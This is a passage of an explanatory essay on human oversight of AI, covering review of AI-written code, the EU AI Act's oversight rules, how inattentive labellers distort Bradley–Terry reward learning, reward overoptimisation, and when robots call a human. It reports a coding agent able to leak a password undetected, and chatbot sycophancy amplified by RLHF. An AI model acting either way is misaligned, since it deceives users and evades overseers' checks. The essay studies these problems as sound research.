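Reviewers did scrutinise some AI-written changes. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, these changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and co-workers, which found 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

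Open projects show a similar but less certain decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests throughout, but that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how people treat its code. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors predates agents.

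Reviewing finished code also misses what else the agent did while writing it. An agent can copy a password to a public website and still deliver a correct program that shows no sign of the leak. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20 per cent logged or audited the agent's actions. Most of the developers found supervision demanding even when their overall workload had gone down.

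### What the law asks, and what might help

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, so most coding agents fall outside the article.

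The duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically can, decision after decision. They propose that a reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't anchor her judgement. At high-stakes moments, the system would also prompt her to give reasons, for example by naming the assumption her approval depends on.

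Their article is a position paper and doesn't test these ideas on agents. Recording a view first suits decisions where the question is already known, such as whether to grant a loan. A programmer can't have an opinion about a command she hasn't seen, though she could write down in advance which files and services the task should touch. Recording a view for each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would also take six hours at 30 seconds each, so the method can cover only a few of them. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly recommends pausing an agent only for high-risk actions, because reviewing everything produces "rubber-stamp approvals", but someone still has to decide correctly which actions are high-risk.

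Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would expose a reviewer who is right 99.9 per cent of the time only because she approves everything. If her employer adds 20 harmless fakes to every 1,000 requests, she will miss all 20, whereas testing her on as many real errors would take about 20,000 requests. The fakes also give her a reason to keep reading, since about one request in 50 is now worth refusing. They have to resemble real errors, or she will learn to spot only the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the scores to judge staff rather than to decide when someone needs a break.

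## What does a machine learn from an inattentive teacher?

If a teacher's choices contain random mistakes, the learner mostly just needs more labels. But mistakes that depend on the question can leave it with the wrong values however many labels it collects.

### Random lapses

The simplest kind of inattentive teacher sometimes stops reading and picks an answer by chance. Suppose she would prefer answer A with probability p if she paid full attention, but a share e of her answers are coin flips. She then picks A with probability

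p′ = p(1 − e) + e/2

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.3, she picks A 78 per cent of the time. Rearranging the formula gives p′ − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½), so lapses pull every preference towards 50 per cent but never past it. Unless all her answers are coin flips, the majority will still favour the better answer once there are enough labels. The learner needs about four times as many labels at 78 per cent as at 90 to be equally sure of that majority. For a closer pair, which she would judge correctly 55 per cent of the time when attentive, the same lapse rate roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

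Lapses also make differences in value look smaller. The *log-odds* of a preference are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and under the Bradley–Terry model they equal the gap between the two scores. When e is 0.3, a gap of 2.20 shrinks by 42 per cent to 1.27, while a gap of 0.41 shrinks by 30 per cent to 0.28, so the learner underestimates large differences most. It still ranks the answers correctly if teachers compare every pair equally often.

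A learner can allow for lapses if it knows how common they are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed that people comparing clips of simulated robots answer at random 10 per cent of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when the difference is extreme. Without this assumption, a learner that scores one clip eight points above another would give a label favouring the lower-scoring clip a one-in-3,000 chance, and would change its scores considerably to explain that label. The assumption raises the chance to at least 5 per cent, so a single mistaken label has little effect on the scores. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10 per cent, and instead estimates the share of random answers from the labels.

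Some mistakes that look like lapses are systematic. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, includes simulated teachers who pick the wrong clip with a fixed probability and short-sighted ones who give more weight to the end of a clip. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one after it, the first of 20 steps has only 14 per cent of the weight of the last. A short-sighted teacher will tend to prefer a robot that stumbles and then stands still to one that walks well and trips at the end, and asking her again produces the same mistake.

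Random mistakes can also do lasting damage when a learner acts on advice straight away, because it has no chance to average them out. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot learning to wipe a table while a second program advised it on some of its moves. They varied how often the robot received advice and how much of the advice was sound. When the robot received advice on a quarter of its moves and 80 per cent of that advice was sound, it did about as well as it did with no advice. When 95 per cent was sound, it did about as well as it did with perfect advice. More frequent advice made little difference, though it slightly lowered the robot's reward when only 75 per cent of the advice was sound.

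In these simulations, robots that ignored most of the advice did better when the advice was poor, partly because a wrong move often ended the attempt. If a task takes 20 moves and 75 per cent of advice is sound, a robot advised on five moves has a 24 per cent chance of getting no bad advice, while one advised on all 20 has a 0.3 per cent chance. The teacher was a program, so the simulations don't show how often people give bad advice, but they suggest that a tired person who corrects a robot live may help more by giving less advice.

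### What attention costs

A real teacher's lapses probably aren't random, because she can choose where to direct her effort. Economists call this *rational inattention*, meaning that a person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting the information it requires. Xing (2026) used this idea in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* to work out what comparisons can reveal about value.

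Before she reads, the teacher doesn't know the relevant evidence, ω, such as whether answer A contains an error. She has some idea of how likely each possibility is, which we can write as μ(ω). Her strategy, π(a | ω), is the probability that she picks answer a when the evidence is ω, and u(a, ω) is her payoff from that choice. She picks the strategy that maximises

expected payoff − κ × I

Here κ is the cost of one unit of information and I is the amount she uses:

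I = Σ μ(ω) π(a | ω) log[π(a | ω) / π̄(a)]

The sum runs over both answers and every possible state of the evidence, and π̄(a) is how often she picks answer a overall. If the text has no effect on how she chooses, π(a | ω) equals π̄(a) and I is zero. The more her choice depends on the evidence, the larger I is and the more attention she needs.

At the best strategy, she can't gain by making one answer slightly more likely and the other slightly less. Setting the derivative to zero shows that u(a, ω) − κ log[π(a | ω) / π̄(a)] must then be the same for both answers. Rearranging gives

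log[π(A | ω) / π(B | ω)] = log[π̄(A) / π̄(B)] + (1/κ)[u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)]

This is a *logit* rule, meaning that the log-odds of her choice rise linearly with the difference in payoff. The slope is 1/κ, so the less effort information takes, the more closely her choice follows the payoffs. The first term on the right is her general leaning towards one answer before she looks at the evidence.

Suppose she expects the first answer to be the better one 60 per cent of the time, and picking the better one is worth one point to her. If κ is 1, her best strategy is to pick the first answer 72 per cent of the time. She then picks the better answer 87 per cent of the time when it is the first, but only 52 per cent of the time when it is the second. If κ is 3, reading takes so much effort that her best strategy is to pick the first answer every time without reading, though an employer might call this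 careless.

Xing assumes that the teacher's payoff matches what the developer wants her to judge. An annotator who earns seven cents whichever answer she picks may gather no information even when doing so takes little effort.

For the rest of the analysis, Xing uses a simpler equation:

log-odds = default tendency + attention multiplier × true difference

The *true difference* is the gap in value according to the teacher's considered judgement. The *attention multiplier* corresponds to 1/κ and varies from question to question with the effort needed to see the difference. The *default tendency* is a pull towards one answer caused by something other than its value, such as its position, length or format. Xing says the derivation motivates this equation but doesn't prove it. The derivation describes choices for a given state of the evidence, and it fails for a teacher who always picks the same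 answer. It also leaves out defaults that come from layout or length rather than from the teacher's expectations.

### Close or hidden

A teacher may choose each of two answers about half the time for either of two reasons. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if the answers have nearly the same value, and "hard because hidden" if one is much better but the difference is hard to see. Two recipes for the same soup may be close in value. The difference is hidden if two summaries of a contract read equally well but one leaves out a penalty clause on page 40.

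Suppose the recipes differ in value by 0.1 and the attention multiplier is 1, while the summaries differ by 2 and the multiplier is 0.05. With no default tendency, the log-odds are 0.1 in both cases, and the teacher picks the better answer 52.5 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry learner therefore gives both pairs a score gap of 0.1, and a chatbot trained on those scores is barely penalised for the missing clause.

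Low attention can't explain every mistake. The multiplier is never negative, so a low multiplier alone can reduce a teacher's accuracy to chance but no lower. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges did worse than chance after one kind of training. In Xing's terms, something such as the argument's confident tone must also have pulled them towards the wrong answer.

The distinction also affects how much the learner can learn from a label. Suppose one answer is two points better and the learner has no idea which. With a multiplier of 1, the teacher's choice gives the learner 0.47 bits of information about which is better. With a multiplier of 0.05, it gives only 0.0018 bits, over 250 times less, even though the learner finds the label equally hard to predict in both cases.

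### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can lead a learner to rank answers wrongly even when most labels on every pair are right. Xing shows this with an example that has no default tendencies and three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The table gives one version of the example, with the probabilities and fitted gaps worked out below.

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Teacher picks the better answer | Fitted score gap |
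|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.27 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.07 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.33 |

This could happen if B and C are almost identical except for an error in C, which stands out when a teacher sees them together. A is organised differently, so comparing it with B or C takes much more work.

The learner has to give each answer a single score. Only gaps matter, so we can set C to 0 and call the other scores x for A and y for B. The labels ask for x − y = 0.4, x = 0.4 and y = 2.0, which can't all be true. When the log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to the least-squares solution, which minimises

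(x − y − 0.4)² + (x − 0.4)² + (y − 2.0)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 0.8 and 2y − x = 1.6. The solution is x = 1.07 and y = 1.33, so B gets a higher score than A.

Log-odds of 2.0 aren't really small, so these scores are only approximate. Solving the exact Bradley–Terry equations numerically gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. Xing also reports that B stays ahead in the exact solution.

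When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins. Answer A might narrowly beat both its rivals, B and C, and win 60 per cent of its comparisons, while B loses narrowly to A but beats C so often that it wins 64 per cent overall. The model would then rank B above A, even though A beats B directly. Counting wins without fitting any scores, as a sports league might, would also put B first.

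The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the teacher happens to see. In the least-squares version, A ranks first if the comparison of B with C appears less than a third as often as each of the others. The reversal also requires very uneven attention. With everything else unchanged, B must beat C about 80 per cent of the time to overtake A, which means an attention multiplier nearly seven times the one for A and C.

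The underlying problem is that the Bradley–Terry model has too few numbers to describe every pattern of preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities but only n − 1 free scores. For 100 answers, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 scores. The model also requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In Xing's example, A would have to beat C at least 88 per cent of the time, but it does so only 60 per cent.

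Xing gives an exact test for whether scores can reproduce the log-odds: the log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit. If the attention multiplier were the same for every pair, the sum would be zero, and the learner would stretch or shrink the true values but keep their order.

Scores can pass the test without measuring value. Suppose attention is even, with a multiplier of 1, but B's neat layout adds 1.5 to its log-odds against either of the others. The learner gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 2.5. The log-odds add up to zero around the loop, but B wrongly comes first. The test is also hard to apply to ordinary training data, because each prompt often has only one pair of answers and so no loops to check. Xing leaves to future work the extension to reward models that generalise across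 prompts.

### Why more labels don't settle it

It may seem that a learner could avoid these errors by collecting more data. More labels do tell it more precisely how often the teacher picks each answer. If she picks A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, and with 10,000 comparisons it is half a point. But 60 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 0.4, and many combinations produce that number:

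| Default tendency | Attention multiplier | True difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, B is the better answer and A wins because of its layout or position. Statisticians would call value, attention and default *not identifiable* from the labels, because different combinations of the three predict exactly the same data. Xing proves that for any set of true values, some set of default tendencies would explain the labels perfectly. A larger reward model can't remove this ambiguity. A Bayesian learner can pick one explanation by assuming that some values are more likely than others, but its choice then comes from those assumptions rather than the labels.

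If the learner knows that the teacher has no default tendencies, it can infer that whichever answer the teacher chooses more often in a pair is the better one. In the three-answer example, it could ignore the fitted scores and rank A, B and C correctly by the majority in each pair, but it still wouldn't know how much better A is than B. Real teachers do have defaults, so a learner needs evidence from outside the labels, such as how long the teacher took, to separate value from attention.

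Even when a learner knows the attention multiplier and there are no defaults, low attention makes labels expensive. Suppose one answer is better by δ and the learner wants to find out which, with at most a chance α of being wrong. If the multiplier is β, Xing shows that it needs at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. With a difference of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is at least four labels when the multiplier is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01. These are minimums that no method can beat. With a multiplier of 0.1, a simple majority vote would need roughly 1,080.

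The square arises because the random error in the observed share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, while a teacher with low attention departs from a 50–50 split by about βδ/4. Halving the multiplier halves this departure, so the learner needs four times as many labels to detect the difference.

A project with a fixed number of paid hours can therefore get more information from fewer, more careful labels. Suppose annotators spend twice as long on each comparison and this doubles the attention multiplier. The project gets half as many labels, but each is worth about four times as much, so it gets twice as much information. If doubling the time raises the multiplier by only about 41 per cent, the two approaches yield the same amount. Below that, quick labels are the better use of the money.

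### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for uneven attention in 57,477 real votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. These pairs form many loops, so Xing could measure how much of the voting pattern no set of scores could explain.

The measure, called the *cyclic share*, is the squared misfit of the best least-squares scores divided by the sum of the squared log-odds. In the three-answer example, each fitted gap differs from its log-odds by 0.67, and the cyclic share is 31 per cent. On Chatbot Arena it was 4.2 per cent, with each pair weighted by its number of votes.

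Chance alone produces some misfit, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes, and measured the cyclic share in each. The average was 2.5 per cent, and a share as high as 4.2 per cent was rare (p = 0.008). A single score for each chatbot is therefore unlikely to explain the votes.

The misfit is small. Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. No single loop of three chatbots stood out. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06), and also including pairs with fewer votes made it statistically insignificant.

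Uneven attention is also only one possible cause of the loops. Xing notes that the votes combine different prompts and different people. If one chatbot writes better code and another better poetry, and users tend to ask different questions of different pairs, loops can appear even if every voter reads carefully. A small cyclic share doesn't show that attention hardly matters, because mixing many prompts may average out uneven attention, and the test would not detect a general liking for long or neat answers.

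### Errors that annotators share

Projects often ask several people to judge each pair of answers so that individual errors cancel out. This works if their mistakes are unrelated and don't favour the same kind of answer. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

Averaging would not remove such a shift. If a share f of the labels comes from annotators in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, a 50 per cent preference becomes 53 per cent. Hiring more people under the same conditions changes neither f nor δ, so the shift stays at three percentage points.

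If annotators who work together also make similar judgements, the shift becomes harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for people in groups of n whose answers have a correlation of ρ:

effective number of people = actual number / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The margin of error on a result near 50 per cent grows from about 3 percentage points to about 14, so a shift of 3 points would be too small to detect reliably. The average size of the shift would be the same even if every annotator worked alone.

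This is an untested hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer severe strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling. But the arithmetic holds for any change in judgement that labellers share. If most of them rely more on length or layout late in a shift, their labels will favour long, neat answers however many people the project hires.

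### What training does with a flawed score

Training can make the effects of even a three-point shift much larger. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the chatbot's original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour, and then rescales the results to add up to one. An error that raises one answer's score by Δr compared with another's therefore multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(Δr/λ).

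Moving a preference from 50 to 53 per cent changes the score gap by 0.12. That raises the odds by only 13 per cent if λ is 1, but more than triples them if λ is 0.1, so two answers that should be equally common appear 77 and 23 per cent of the time. In the exact solution to Xing's three-answer example, B also led A by about 0.12, although A should have led. With λ at 0.1, training would more than triple the ratio of B to A.

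*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this effect for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It proves that light training makes sycophancy more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under heavy training, the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make sycophancy more common even if corrections score higher on average. If the original chatbot almost never agrees with a particular error, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

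To test this, the researchers took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief. They had a chatbot write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Next, they had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

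This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies an existing bias, whatever its direction. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because Shapira and colleagues tested finished reward models rather than the people who labelled the data. They suggest that annotators may favour answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. Sharing the user's belief would be a failure of knowledge rather than attention.

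Training can also make a chatbot worse when its teacher makes no careless mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced costly human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons without random errors, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The chatbot's score from the gold model rose at first and later fell, while its scores from the smaller models kept rising.

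When the researchers simply picked the answer with the highest score out of many, the gold score fitted the formula

R = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. More comparisons improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

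Random error in the scores probably can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose each score is the answer's true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average then has an expected true value only two points above average, because half the apparent advantage is noise. Expected true value still rises as the learner selects higher scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different form or some other kind of error was involved. A systematic error, such as a preference for a feature that stops helping when taken to extremes, could produce a fall.

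More labels allow a developer to optimise further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, combined a mathematical model with experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far training may move the chatbot. If K isn't the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K only in line with log M, since training beyond what the labels support risks making the chatbot worse.

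The same pattern held when they added random noise to the labels, but the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the chance of an answer being preferred depended only on the two answers' values. Limiting K protects less against a shared preference for agreement or neat layout. Shapira and colleagues' result for light training implies that if agreeable or neatly laid-out answers score higher on average, even a little optimisation makes them more common.

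## Can the teacher be asked fewer and easier questions?

If a thousand times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only 41 per cent, choosing the questions more carefully may be worthwhile. In *active querying*, the learner keeps a list of the values the teacher might hold, asks the question that should shorten the list most, and updates the list after each answer.

This works extremely well with a perfect teacher. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, and her ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. If each question rules out half the remaining range whichever way she answers, ten questions narrow it to about a centimetre per second. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to show the problem with such questions. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second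 splits the range exactly in half, but she can't tell those speeds apart.

### Questions nobody can answer

Many robotics researchers chose questions by a method called *volume removal*. With two options, it gives each question the score

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

Here p̄ is the probability that the teacher picks the first option, averaged over all the values she might hold. The score is highest when p̄ is one half, so the method favors questions whose answers the learner can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, although its answer teaches the learner nothing. They think the method works in practice only because the computer's search tends to miss the highest-scoring question and return a more useful one.

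An answer can be unpredictable because the learner doesn't know what the teacher wants, or because she would be guessing herself. To separate these, Bıyık and colleagues use *mutual information*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about her values:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes/no answer, and p is the probability that the teacher picks the first option if she holds a particular set of values. The formula is the learner's uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty she would have herself.

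To compare some questions about the plate, suppose that her satisfaction drops by one point for every metre per second away from her ideal, and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If all ideals between 0 and 10 are equally likely, the scores are:

| Question | Volume removal score | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Teacher's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
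| 5 or 5 m/s? | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 m/s? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Volume removal gives the same score to a question comparing 2.5 with 7.5 metres per second as to one comparing 4.9 with 5.1, but the first is about a hundred times as informative. Someone whose ideal speed is 2 metres per second picks 2.5 over 7.5 more than 99 per cent of the time, but picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55 per cent of the time.

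Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in two simulations (a car and a robot that tosses objects into baskets) and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, though this difference was significant only in the simulations. At the end of the simulations, participants saw one behaviour based on each method's estimate of their values, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain.

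This shows that a learner can choose easier questions and still learn more from them, but volume removal is a weak baseline. In the paper's simulations, users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones. The advantage was also largest early on, which makes sense because only close questions remain once the learner has narrowed the teacher's ideal to between 4.8 and 5.2.

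Another way to avoid identical options is to train several reward models and show people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Christiano's team used this method to choose clips of simulated robots. If two clips are identical, every model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, so the pair is never chosen.

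None of these methods accounts for how hard a difference is to see. The formula treats a question as easy if the options differ a lot in value, so it would greatly overrate how easy it is to compare the two contract summaries, where the teacher barely notices the missing penalty clause. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on an accurate model of the person, and they show how a learner could estimate the general level of noise in her choices. But a single estimate per person can't capture attention that varies from question to question, and choosing a question doesn't make her more attentive to it.

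### Knowing when to stop

With active querying, the learner can also decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. They prove that the learner should stop as soon as the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question. Questions become less informative as the learner finds out more, so a question that isn't worth asking now won't become worth asking later.

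Someone still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. The proof also assumes that the effort a question takes is fixed, so it doesn't cover a tired teacher who would find the same question easier tomorrow. With such a teacher, the learner may do better to wait than to stop. Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated users, where it ended the questioning at close to the best moment.

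### Calling the teacher over

When a machine learns by acting, either the teacher or the machine also has to decide which moments need the teacher's attention. The teacher would have to watch all the time to do this, and the machine may have learned too little to recognise the moments that matter.

Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, divided the job between them. Their learner played the video game Pac-Man and had a teacher who could suggest a limited number of moves. Both judged how much was at stake by the *importance* of a position, which is the gap between the expected future score after the best move and after the worst. The procedure works as follows:

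1. The learner estimates the importance of its position and calls the teacher if the estimate is above 50 points.
2. The teacher makes her own, better estimate. If it is above 200 points and the learner is about to make the wrong move, she corrects it.
3. Once she has corrected it, she keeps watching until it no longer needs help, and then waits for the next call.

A teacher who watched constantly had to look at 72,382 positions before using up her advice. With the shared procedure she looked at 64,711, about 11 per cent fewer, and the learner did just as well. But the teaching was spread over about 140 games instead of 90. Amir and colleagues point out that whether it matters more to reduce the looking or the number of games depends on the setting. The driver of a partly self-driving car is there anyway, so having to look less often helps. An expert paid by the hour would cost more because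 the teaching takes longer.

The saving was much larger, about 92,000 positions, when the learner had first practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, which improved its own estimates of importance. Letting the learner decide on its own when to call the teacher reduced the teacher's work far more, to 6,359 positions at most, but the learner learned less. Calling the teacher whenever the learner was unsure which move was best also worked badly, because it is often unsure when all the moves are about equally good and the choice matters little.

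The teacher in these experiments was another program, so fatigue and interruptions did not affect it. A person might well prefer 72,000 consecutive positions to 64,000 scattered ones.

### Counting the cost of each switch

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include interruptions in the calculation. They define the burden on a person who helps a robot as

burden = C × (L + I)

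where C is the number of times she has to take over, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions she performs each time. Time is measured in steps, with one action per step.

Their robot calls her in two situations. One is *novelty*, when the robot reaches a state unlike those in its training. To detect this, the researchers train several versions of the robot's control program on different samples of her demonstrations and measure how much the versions' proposed actions differ. The other is *risk*, when the robot will probably fail even though the state may be familiar, for example because a ring it is trying to place on a peg has got stuck. A separate model estimates the chance of success, and the risk is one minus that estimate.

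The person sets only how often she is willing to be called. If she chooses 1 per cent of steps, the robot calls her when novelty or risk is higher than in 99 per cent of the states it has visited. It takes control back only when its proposed actions are close to hers and the risk has dropped below the median. This stricter condition prevents control from passing back and forth every few seconds.

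The researchers compared ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods on the simulated ring-and-peg task. In HG-DAgger the person decides when to step in, and in the others the robot asks for help.

| Method | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
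| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least but required the most actions from them. By the formula, its burden is lower than SafeDAgger's only if each switch counts as more than about 8 steps, and lower than LazyDAgger's only if each counts as more than about 52. The extra human actions may explain some of its success, since they gave the robot more than twice as many examples to learn from. They can't explain all of it, because a version without the novelty rule used 35.1 human actions per attempt and succeeded only 49 per cent of the time.

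The savings were clearer in an experiment that resembled real supervision. Ten people looked after three simulated robots at once and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger, and people found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. People also stepped in 7.9 times instead of 10 and performed fewer actions. With HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots and couldn't play the game, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

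Ten people is a small sample, but the gap in completed tasks is large compared with the variation between people. The result supports calling a person only when needed, at least for a robot that already has some skill. Newer systems such as *UniIntervene++* (2026) go further and keep the person only as a backup.

### Silence from a confident learner

All these methods rely on the learner to detect when it needs help. If its models share a mistake, they agree with one another, so estimated novelty is low and the learner doesn't call the teacher.

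Hoque and colleagues measured something close to this by letting each trained robot attempt the task 20 times with a person available to help. ThriftyDAgger succeeded every time, but LazyDAgger succeeded only 11 times. In the other nine attempts, the robot presumably didn't call for help in time or took control back too early. The person could have completed the task, since people who chose when to step in succeeded in all 20 attempts.

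Amir and colleagues deliberately gave a learner a blind spot. They trained it in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, the large dots that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts, and then moved it to the full game. Without advice, it never learned to use the pellets, because it had already learned to give them little weight. With advice, it improved quickly, and calling the teacher in important positions still worked best. So a learner with a blind spot can still call at useful moments, as long as enough else is at stake in the same positions.

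Random checks offer some protection, because they don't depend on the learner's confidence. But they find rare mistakes slowly. If a learner is confidently wrong in one action out of 500 and a person checks a random 1 per cent of its actions, she will find one of these mistakes about once every 50,000 actions.

### Saying what to do instead of what was wrong

The form of a question also affects how much people are willing to answer. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 people to help a program drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rolling it back and forth to build up speed. Ten people gave *evaluative* advice, approving or disapproving of the last action, and ten gave *informative* advice, saying whether the car should go left or right next. Both groups had half a second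 to respond to each step.

People who told the car what to do gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was more accurate. But the researchers had explained the solution to everyone beforehand, so these people knew what to recommend. Someone who can recognise a good answer but couldn't write one might find it harder to give instructions.

With ten people in each group, a few keen participants could also account for much of the difference. Bignold and colleagues treated questionnaire results as significant up to a p-value of 0.1146, exactly the value they found for one reported difference. None of the three questionnaire results they tested is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

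Other evidence suggests that people like to give instructions. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people used rewards to teach a simulated agent to bake a cake. The researchers told participants that they couldn't tell the agent what to do, but people still rewarded objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl. When the researchers changed the program to treat these rewards as hints, the agent learned significantly better.

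An instruction can also carry more information than a verdict. Choosing one of eight possible actions provides up to three bits, while "right" or "wrong" provides at most one. In the car experiment, people had only two choices for either kind of advice, so this difference can't explain why they gave more instructions.

### Scores, ties and shorter excerpts

In theory, scores also carry more information than comparisons. Someone who has read four answers can compare them in two separate pairs, which gives up to two bits. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, and scoring each on a six-point scale gives up to 10.3 bits.

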